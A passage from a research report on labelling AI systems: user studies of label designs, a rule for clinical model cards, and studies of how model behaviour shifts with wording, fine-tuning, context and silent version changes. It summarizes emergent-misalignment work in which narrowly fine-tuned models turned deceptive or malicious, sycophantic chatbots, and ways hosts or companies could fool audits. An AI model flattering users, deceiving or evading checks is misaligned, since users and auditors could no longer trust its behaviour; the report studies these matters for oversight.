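- Ways to report a problem, the operator's registered address and any certificates.
- The date of the last edit and a QR code leading to the full report.

The study had 235 participants in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts, and 105 members of the public who matched the population in age, sex and race. Everyone read about two invented supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. They read about one on the card and about the other in a longer report with the same kinds of content. After reading each description, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words supporting or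 opposing the system. Members of the public wrote to the operator, and the professionals wrote to an ethics committee.

Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had read. A vague email that could have been about any AI system scored 1. A score of 5 required a clear recommendation and varied arguments specific to the system.

| Group | Email score, report | Email score, card | Time, report | Time, card |
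|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card improved the emails by at least one point in every group, and people finished sooner. Members of the public gave an average of 2.3 arguments with the card and 1.6 with the report, and 70% of them preferred the card. This is the best evidence that a short label helps ordinary people use information about an AI system. Kelley and colleagues similarly found that a standard grid is easier to use than a full privacy policy.

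The scoring favoured the card to some extent. It rewarded emails that covered risks, benefits, data and safeguards, which are all headings on the card, so someone who copied a phrase from each section would do well. The scorers had also helped to create the card. A high score shows that a person found and organised relevant material, but they could cite the accuracy figure without knowing what it meant. Even with the card, the public's emails averaged slightly below the middle of the scale. Some participants found the card too simple for a serious decision, and one developer suspected that something was "missing in the big picture".

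### Labels that show energy use

Most labels for AI systems are meant to inform people about risk. An energy label can inform an immediate choice, since many chatbots let people choose between a large model and a smaller one that uses less electricity. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) gave 365 people in Britain such a choice between two fictional models, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants saw only the stars. Others also saw a grade modelled on the EU's energy label, with an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one.

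The energy grade raised the share of people choosing the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%, and the increase was greater among people with stronger environmental attitudes. That is a very large effect for a one-letter label, but participants lost little by using the weaker model for a few minutes of chat. People who rely on a chatbot at work might choose differently.

Both options ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, but among people who saw the energy grades, those who chose the efficient option were less satisfied with it (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experience what they expect. If they are right, a label that steers people towards small models could also make them underrate those models.

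The study can't show that the energy grade caused that effect, because the three stars had already marked the efficient model as weaker. People also chose their own model, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how critically they judge products. Showing some people the grades without the stars, and assigning the models at random, would separate these explanations. The researchers also looked for a rebound, in which people who had made a green choice then use the chatbot more. They found none, but by their own calculation the test had little chance of detecting one.

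An energy grade also depends on conditions that a buyer rarely sees. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* shows a prototype that grades an image-recognition model for one task, on one type of chip, with one version of the supporting software. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about labels of this kind for *Bridging the Communication Gap* and found a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. A label that leaves out the chip is easier to read, but its grade is harder to interpret.

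### Warnings about a chatbot's behaviour

A label can also state how a system tends to behave. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. The 2,610 people in the analysis had each been in a dispute with someone they knew or dealt with, and discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side.

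Some people saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the chat. One version of the banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, another added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. The two stronger banners lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their inclination to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw these banners were about as convinced as everyone else that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

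The label was accurate, and people seem to have taken it in, since it changed their view of the chatbot. But it didn't clearly reduce their belief that they were right, which was the judgement they needed it for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may not think a general warning applies to them, or that feeling understood influences them in a way that a factual statement can't undo. The null result is less firm than the paper's title implies. The researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that mattered, but their estimates for the stronger banners are consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.20 in that belief. The experiment also had no group with a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much influence a perfect warning would have had to remove.

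### How many studies tested comprehension

Together, these five experiments had 3,612 participants. The researchers measured trust, intentions, choices, satisfaction and the quality of emails, but not comprehension. No known study has measured comprehension for an AI-system label, though one may have gone unnoticed in a field this scattered. This doesn't cover algorithm registers or notices of automated decisions, which none of the five experiments tested.

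Bogucka and colleagues describe two earlier studies that came close to testing whether labels improve understanding. Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts longer and shorter model cards. People considered the longer cards less understandable, but this was their opinion of the cards, not a test of their knowledge. The shorter cards also made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Shen and colleagues tested a single element, the table that shows how often a model's yes-or-no predictions are right or wrong. Non-experts understood it better when its terms referred to a concrete situation and arrows showed the order in which to read it.

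Researchers already use questions with right answers to test how well people understand explanations of individual predictions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) scored 316 people on how accurately they understood explanations of a credit model, and about 71% of them claimed no more than "some knowledge" of AI. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad et al. (2023) showed people a patient's details and asked which details had influenced an AI's estimate of the risk of heart disease, then had them read an explanation and answer again. The same before-and-after design would suit a notice of an automated decision, which is supposed to convey the logic involved.

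A quiz about the face-recognition checkout could ask whether the shop links a customer's face to past purchases, how many customers in a thousand the system would misidentify, and whom to contact about a mistake. The second question would probably be the hardest, because readers have to turn an accuracy percentage into an expected number of errors. It is also the one they couldn't answer from a seal or a risk level.

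### The American rule for clinical software

The United States introduced a detailed AI-system label for clinicians and is now withdrawing it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software in which hospitals keep patient records, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some programmes of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give its users 31 facts called "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance plans. ONC called these the "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification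 Program* (2026).

Less than a year after the duty took effect, ONC proposed to remove it, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The law firm Reed Smith attributes the proposal to a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI (*HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, cut only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*) but still eliminated the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). It takes effect 60 days after publication, in late December, with some parts following on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

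ONC cited a lack of demonstrated utility after less than a year, which is little time to demonstrate any, and this doesn't show that the information was useless. The rule required developers to make the facts available, but doctors wouldn't necessarily see them when an alert appeared. Doctors deciding whether to act on an alert may have no time to read 31 entries, but the staff who choose a hospital's software could use them to reject a tool that its developer had never tested on patients like the hospital's. A fair test would have looked for benefits in both purchasing and treatment decisions.

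### A proposed label for effects on people

The source attributes described a tool's origins and performance. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) propose a nutrition label that describes how a chatbot treats its users. They object that developers write their own model cards and focus on technical performance, and that parents, teachers and clinicians are unlikely to consult researchers' published rankings.

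The label's figures come from simulated conversations. The researchers drew up 809 measures from 26 existing or newly submitted sets of tests. Some measures describe good behaviour, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and others describe harmful behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. For each measure, an AI model plays a teenager or an adult for six turns and tries to make the chatbot fail, and another AI model judges the transcript. Across 48,540 conversations with ten leading models, the chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. When human experts reviewed some conversations, their majority verdict agreed with the AI judge in 83.3% of cases.

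The label would have two advantages over most others. People outside the company produce the figures, and a reader who doubts a score can trace it to the underlying tests and transcripts. The label would also report behaviour, which seals such as the Digital Trust Label largely leave out.

The 53.1% doesn't mean that a chatbot harms people in almost half of their conversations, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures and most ordinary users aren't. The name "Impact on humans" also overstates what was tested, since no human took part in the conversations, though the researchers chose many of the behaviours because earlier studies had linked them to effects on people. A model can score well on physical health and badly on learning, which a single total would hide, so the project's website breaks down each model's results by area. A parent choosing a homework helper would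 have to know to look for the learning score from the tests with simulated teenagers.

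## Measurements of how AI behaviour changes with prompting, fine-tuning and context

A score on an AI-system label, such as the ones ImpactBench proposes for chatbots, comes from testing the system under one set of conditions. To measure how much the score changes under other conditions, researchers change one thing at a time and count how often a behaviour occurs. They might reword a question, rewrite the instructions from the company that runs the product, or compare a model with a copy that has had further training.

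A difference between counts of a model's answers before and after a change can mislead. Chance alone can change an answer, so researchers either switch off the model's randomness or ask each question several times. When the change is further training, they also need a control copy trained on harmless answers to the same questions, since any training might alter a model. There are too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have another AI model sort them, and an apparent change in behaviour can come from that grading.

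### Rewording the question

The grading method explains part of an older finding that language models' scores depend heavily on how prompts are phrased. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of about 45 points between the scores of Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat on its best and worst prompts. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. On one multiple-choice test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, under a rigid method that compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. When an AI judge decided whether each written answer matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

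A model's average score can stay steady even when its answers to individual questions change. Human graders checked 50 questions from each of the six tests that Hua and colleagues used. On 27% of these questions, the same model was right under some versions of the instructions and wrong under others.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reworded the questions themselves. One AI model wrote about 20 new versions of each problem, and another discarded any whose correct answer had changed. Eight downloadable open models then answered 500 problems from each of three tests with randomness switched off. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly answered a problem about the combined thickness of four books, both in its original wording and in a version set in an artist's studio. When the problem became a series of short questions, Phi-4 replied that it lacked enough information.

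On school mathematics problems, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 99.2% if getting any version right counted, and 38.2% if it had to get every version right. The last measure is very strict, since a model with a 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because strong models lost far more correct answers than they gained when problems were reworded. Much of that pattern arises because a model that starts at 93% can gain at most seven points.

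The two studies are compatible because a model's average over many questions can vary little with phrasing even when its answer to a particular question depends on the wording.

### Rewording a political question

Opinions have no correct answer, so researchers measure how far a model's stated position moves. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with questions on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some pairs of questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term switched which side the model's answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open models and 4.2% for three closed models, which are available only through a company's service.

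How often models switched sides depended on the model and the answer format. Open models switched sides in 24.0% of pairs when they had to pick a point on a scale and in 9.8% when they wrote freely. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%.

Some movement may be reasonable, because the two terms carry different assumptions and a person might also answer differently. The effect of telling the model about the user is harder to defend. When a short biography described the user as liberal or conservative, all eight models in that test shifted their answers towards the user's side. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

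*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that neutral changes in survey design, such as asking a model to compare options instead of rating each one, often moved its apparent preference by more than one standard deviation of people's answers.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Fine-tuning can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the training examples. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), this line of research began when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on examples of insecure computer code. Afterwards it sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it under other conditions, including training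 by reward instead of by example.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models, each trained separately on 13 narrow datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on 3,202 test items, and left out any item on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour they calculated how much of the possible worsening had occurred:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

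If a model deceived in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, the shift is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. A shift of zero means no change.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Control copies trained on good answers to the same questions barely shifted, so the bad answers caused the shift rather than training itself. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its shift may reflect lost ability rather than malicious behaviour. Qwen's near-zero result may be a side effect of the training method, which adjusts only parts of a model and may have left much of Qwen's unusual design unchanged.

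One overall score can hide which behaviours changed. Most earlier studies used eight general questions and reported the share of misaligned answers. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the general questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Betley and colleagues' result for GPT-4o therefore did not reappear in these models on the original questions.

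Other researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it first seemed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They also found that the quick recovery after a little good training, suggested by earlier work, largely disappeared once they accounted for the length of the answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that models gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on harmless data about tastes in art, and 4.5% after training on crude but harmless humour preferences. Another team had found 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Either harmless data can do similar damage, or the usual measure picks up something other than malice. The near-zero shifts in Domingues and colleagues' controls support the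 second explanation, though those controls used different data.

Companies that adjust a chatbot's tone may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on them. On factual and medical questions, the warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors on average than the originals, which had error rates between 4% and 35%. When the user mentioned being sad, the gap was 11.9 points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

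Ordinary tests would have missed this, because scores for general knowledge and mathematics hardly moved, apart from one small model's drop in general knowledge, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Two models trained on cold versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth seems to have caused the errors. Checking the training data does not guarantee an unchanged model either, since Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data which passes screening can still shift a model's behaviour.

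### Instructions from the company that runs the product

A company can also ask for a warmer tone in its instructions to the model. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tried this on two models, errors rose in a similar way, but the increase was smaller and less consistent than after training.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested how system prompt instructions change which requests a model refuses. The study gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of instruction, such as "refuse", "answer" or "ask for clarification", and analysed the results with the signal detection measures that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used for AI-content labels. Here sensitivity (d′) measures how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower bias (c) means it refuses more of both.

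More precise instructions lowered the bias and left the sensitivity about the same.

| Instruction | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Names a priority, such as safety | 2.36 | 0.506 |
| Also states when to apply it | 2.35 | 0.435 |
| Also states what to do in doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.363 |

The kind of instruction mattered more. Bias averaged 0.302 when the instructions stressed refusing and 0.553 when they stressed answering, and it rose in all 13 models. At a sensitivity of 2.4, a model with a bias of 0.302 would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones, while a model with a bias of 0.553 would refuse about 74% and 4%. A company can therefore make a chatbot stricter or more lenient with a few sentences, but this will hardly make it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, which depended mostly on the model the company had chosen.

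The evidence is more limited for the most capable models. Ten open models handled 850 requests under each instruction, but the three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled only 28 to 30 each. A small AI model sorted the answers, and it agreed with a human checker on 69% of 105 answers from the frontier models.

### Long conversations, tools and reasoning effort

Instructions can have less effect as a conversation continues. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), researchers told three models to be sarcastic or cold and tracked their behaviour over 100 turns. The sarcastic versions became less hostile and the cold ones warmer, drifting back towards each model's usual style.

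Long conversations can also make models less accurate. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces. Models often guessed at missing details, gave an early answer and then relied on it too heavily. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than lose ability. They describe a method that recovers much of the loss. Under either explanation, a user who reveals a task bit by bit gets worse answers unless the company has applied such a fix.

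Not all models show this decline. *PASK* (2026) followed conversations of up to 60 turns and found that Gemini-3-Flash's score rose at first, from 85.6 to 89.2 points by the third group of four turns. GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3 over the conversation.

Tools add another source of variation, because a model that can send email or delete files can do things that a plain chatbot can't. *SafetyDrift* (2026) recorded 182 runs of an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet. The share that ended in a safety violation was 2% for system administration, 5% for fixing code, 60% for handling data and 100% for research communications. Nineteen runs with a smaller Claude model gave a similar pattern, so the researchers attributed the differences to the tasks and tools rather than the model. They didn't test an agent on the same task with and without a particular tool, so the study can't show how much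 the tools alone contributed.

Many products also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared settings across 21 models and found that more effort mainly made them more consistent. The share of question families that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got right in all four attempts rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon's share rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. At either setting, models got close to 100% of the families right at least once.

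More effort does not always improve a model's score. *CaveBench* (2026) tested models on the same 200 questions about physical apparatus at two effort settings. With more effort, the score of the OpenAI model Sol rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, but the score of a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the model Inkling solved 16 more questions overall at medium effort than at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort. Some of those losses may be due to chance, since a model can solve a question once without being able to solve it reliably.

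### The same name on a different model

A product can also change while the user's wording, the instructions and the settings stay the same, because the developer may retrain the model or replace it under the same name. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that a deployed model's behaviour can change between versions without announcement, and not always for the better. Companies offer "pinned" versions to reassure customers that a model will stay the same. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may still alter the software or hardware behind a pinned version, or adjust the model to block a newly discovered way around its safeguards.

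Open models add another party, the host, a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it. Several hosts may offer the same model under the same name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) argues that hosts have a reason to substitute a smaller or compressed version, because large models are expensive to run. Compression, or quantization, stores each of the model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and can change the answers. Poor compression can stop a model from working at all, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports on such models in public registries. It also mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, a tool that checks how other companies run one family of models.

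Outsiders can detect such changes, but not easily. One method is to send the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that this method does poorly at detecting compression and that a dishonest host can defeat it. For example, a host that recognises the test questions could send them to the genuine model and send all other questions to a cheaper one.

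A better method uses the probabilities that a model calculates for each possible next word. These shift with the slightest change to the model, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* shows that they can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. However, the method requires a service that returns the probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, did so. To check that a host is running the right model, and not just whether the model has changed, an auditor also needs a reference copy, which outsiders can't get for a closed model. These papers show that unannounced changes are possible and detectable, but nobody appears to have measured how often they happen.

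### Who makes the changes and who could know

Different people make these changes, and the person who makes a change is often the only one who knows about it.

| Change | Who makes it | Who could know |
|---|---|---|
| New version or further training of the base model | Developer | Developer; others if it announces the change or they test repeatedly |
| Fine-tuning for a particular product | Deployer | Deployer; developer if the training runs on its service |
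| Instructions and tools | Deployer | Deployer; developer if it runs the model; users only if someone tells them |
| Compression or new serving software | Host, which may be the developer | Host; auditors with word probabilities and, for a first check, a reference copy |
| Reasoning effort | Deployer or user | Whoever chooses the setting |
| Wording, personal details and length of conversation | User | User; deployer, from its records, after the conversation |

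Openness helps with some of these rows and hurts with others. Anyone can download an open model and test it, but its developer can't know who has fine-tuned it or what instructions they gave it. The developer of a closed model can see much more of what deployers do, but its own actions are much less visible to outsiders. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained the four open models themselves but had to use OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o, so OpenAI could have known about that change, while Meta could not have known about the changes to its Llama models.

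Users cause many changes in an AI's behaviour without realising it. Someone who writes "illegal immigrants" doesn't see the answer that "undocumented migrants" would have produced. The developer could measure the difference by running both versions, but can't know in advance which wording each user will choose.

### What stays stable

A label needs a stable measurement to report. Gupta and Tanwisuth's sensitivity figures varied much more between models than between instructions, but their absolute values changed when the researchers tested a different set of requests. The figures are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same requests.

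Rankings were fairly stable too. When Hua and colleagues used the AI judge, the order of the seven models on a multiple-choice test hardly changed across the 12 versions of the instructions, with an average correlation of 0.95. On a much harder science test, the correlation was 0.90 for all seven models but only 0.50 for the four open ones. Rankings are therefore more reliable for models of clearly different ability than for models of similar ability.

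The direction of a change can also be predictable when its size is not. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' experiments, politically loaded terms moved every model's answers towards the side that normally uses them, although some models moved several times as far as others. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found no clear effect of reasoning effort on which options Claude Opus 5 picked when it had to choose. But the highest setting made the model reason visibly on only about a fifth of the questions, so the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

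The models that Domingues and colleagues trained differed widely in how much they changed, so how easily a model changes might be a lasting property of that model. But the team trained each model only once on each dataset, and a second run could show whether Ministral would again shift a lot and Qwen only a little.

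## What a fixed vocabulary can truthfully say about a system whose behaviour varies

A fixed vocabulary sets the terms on a label, but the entries beside them can change. "Error rate" can stay on every label for ten years while the figure next to it changes every month. Standardized labels are therefore still possible for AI models, which behave differently after new instructions, further training or a long conversation, but some entries go out of date much sooner than others, depending on what they describe.

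Besides process and behavioural claims, labels can carry configuration claims, which identify a product's parts, such as the model, its version and its settings.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it false | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | AI helped to write this article | Nothing that happens after publication | The publisher |
| Process | A person reviews each decision | Reviewers skip cases or approve them without examining them | The deployer, if it checks its reviewers |
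| Configuration | This product runs version 3 of a named model | Someone replaces, retrains or compresses the model | Whoever runs the model |
| Behavioural | 4% of answers are wrong | Any of those changes, new instructions or tools, or users who ask different questions | Anyone who tests the system on the users' own kind of question |

### Process claims

A statement that a person reviews each decision is true only as long as people keep reviewing them, whereas a statement that AI helped write an article stays true but gives readers little information.

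The AI Act exempts human-reviewed text from its labelling duty, so the European Commission had to define human review. According to ContentGrip's *The EU AI Act made your agency’s AI review process*, the Commission means deliberate examination of the substance by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, rather than cosmetic checking. Under that definition, a claim of human review can become false without anyone deciding to change the process, because reviewers can tire, as the developers in *Habituation at the Gate* may have done.

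A deployer could support the claim with a figure, such as the share of the software's decisions that reviewers overturned last year. A share near zero would be ambiguous, because the software might have been right. The deployer could also plant a few wrong decisions among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and count how many the reviewers catch.

The exemption also lets publishers leave the AI notice off an article that AI wrote. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to having policies for human review or editorial control, and media companies may rely on their existing procedures (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). A reader who takes a missing notice to mean that no AI was involved could therefore be wrong even when the publisher has followed the rules.

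### Configuration claims

Outsiders usually can't check a configuration claim, though it looks easy to keep true because the company knows which model it is running. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on what they disclose after release. All nine give their models versioned names, and seven publish safety results with figures. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one the company tested.

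Part of the trouble is that safety reports can use different names from the ones developers see. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers select dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't link its names to the dated versions. Only Anthropic named a fixed version as the one it had evaluated, and even then some of its scores for dangerous abilities were the highest from several internal versions.

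DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A label reading "runs on deepseek-chat" would have stayed true throughout but become less informative with each release. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated version it was using.

A model's name and version aren't enough to describe how a system behaves. Microsoft's Azure service by default applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can refuse different requests on the two services. A complete entry would have to cover the filters, instructions, tools and any compression.

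Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents that changes whenever they do. Someone who tests a model can note the hash and later request the same version. Users still have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, but the entry would at least refer to a single version. A single rater assigned Abraham and Bucknall's scores, and a co-author then audited the rater's evidence. The scores measure what companies publish, not the records they keep internally.

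### One model with two error rates

Behavioural claims are the hardest to keep true, because they can become false even when nobody has changed the system. Suppose a system gets 2% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones wrong. Its developer tests it on 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. It makes 40 errors, 16 on the easy questions and 24 on the hard ones, so the developer truthfully puts a 4% error rate on the label.

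A deployer buys a system that gets 2% of easy questions and 12% of hard ones wrong. The deployer's customers ask 300 easy questions for every 700 hard ones, so per 1,000 questions the system makes 6 errors on the easy ones and 84 on the hard ones, an error rate of 9%. With the same model, version and instructions, that rate could be anything from 2% to 12%, depending on the share of hard questions.

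The label's entry is still true as a record of the test, in which this version got 40 of the 1,000 questions wrong. But the deployer wanted a prediction, and as a prediction the entry was wrong by more than half.

The mix of questions can also change which product has the lower error rate. Suppose a rival system gets 5% of questions wrong, whether they are easy or hard.

| Share of hard questions | First system | Rival system |
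|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the developer's test | 4% | 5% |
| 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 70%, as with the deployer's customers | 9% | 5% |

The labels would lead this deployer to choose the worse product. This matters more than an inaccurate figure, because comparing products is the main reason for having standardized labels.

In a real American case with a similar cause, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed it was more than 98% accurate "across all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and that independent tests on general-purpose content found it 53% accurate. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on a set of half human and half AI texts. Workado settled the case. The claim might have been defensible if limited to academic writing, so its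 scope may have been false rather than its number.

### Stating test conditions or giving a range

American fuel-economy labels show separate figures for city and highway driving. A label for the system above could also list separate figures, 2% for easy questions and 12% for hard ones, along with the 80/20 mix in the test. The developer would have to publish results for each type of question, and the deployer would have to find out what mix its customers ask. The deployer could then work out the 9% before buying.

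Drivers know whether they are on a highway, but people often can't tell in advance which questions will be hard for a model. A model that answers a question correctly can fail when the question is reworded. Deployers' instructions and fine-tuning can also change the 2% and 12%, in which case weighting the original figures correctly still gives the wrong answer.

Shen and colleagues found that a concrete situation helps non-experts, which suggests that "questions about drug doses" would work better than "hard questions". People may still not apply the figure to themselves, as seems to have happened with the warnings about a flattering chatbot. A deployer with time to do the arithmetic is therefore a more realistic audience for it than the deployer's customers.

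A range can mean two different things. One is the margin of error due to chance. With 40 errors in 1,000 questions, the usual 95% margin is about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the developer would state 2.8% to 5.2%. That range leaves out the deployer's 9% because it covers only other samples with the same mix of questions. The other is the spread across all mixes, 2% to 12%, which is true for every deployer but so wide that it includes the rival's 5%. The 12% also depends on which questions the developer thought to test.

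A grade names a range of measurements. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) sort an AI system's measurements into a few levels. Their simplest example uses only accuracy, with cut-offs at 0.68 and 0.9. Small fluctuations then rarely change the level, so companies don't have to reassess constantly. But error rates of 4% and 9% (accuracies of 0.96 and 0.91) both earn the top level, so the grade can stay true while the number of errors more than doubles. Ferrario and Hatherley see this problem and propose a second, finer threshold for telling users about changes within a level. Experiments have not tested how people read error ranges, but Pfeuffer's participants trusted products with green labels more even though the colours were arbitrary, so people probably wouldn't look for variation behind a good grade.

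### Dates, versions and notices of change

Adding a date and a version number to "4% of answers are wrong" limits the claim to one version at one time. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes a label of this kind as a machine-readable record of the system's identity and purpose, its risk category, standardized measurements, and controls such as monitoring and incident reporting. A digital signature would show who issued the record and reveal any tampering, but it wouldn't show that the figures are correct or that the company still runs the version they describe.

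Someone must also decide when a change to the system calls for a new label. Small adjustments can each seem too minor to report and still add up to a large shift. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) illustrates this with a system used inside a company, which the company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily throughout February. Relabelling after every change would solve this in principle, but Ferrario and Hatherley argue that it would overwhelm users with trivial notices. This is plausible, since people become habituated to permission prompts.

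Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company's duty should depend on how its model changes. If the model's abilities jump, or it starts refusing many more or fewer requests, the company would have to evaluate it in full again. If its answers to a large fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold, the company would have to update the documentation. If the instructions, filters or tools change, the company would only have to record this in a public log within a set time. Companies could, however, keep answers to the fixed prompts steady while behaviour elsewhere changes. They suggest rotating the prompts or letting outside testers keep some of them secret, which they say would reduce the problem but not remove it.

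There is little evidence on whether readers would use a date. Bogucka and colleagues' one-page card included the date of its last edit, but they scored participants' emails on their recommendations and arguments, so a reader who ignored the date could still score well. Version numbers probably mean even less to someone who has seen only one version. They are most useful to deployers and auditors who compare labels over time.

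### Changes declared in advance

American rules for medical devices let a manufacturer obtain approval for future changes together with the device itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the document that lists them a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan has three parts:

- A description of the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make.
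- A protocol for developing and testing each one, with pass marks set in advance.
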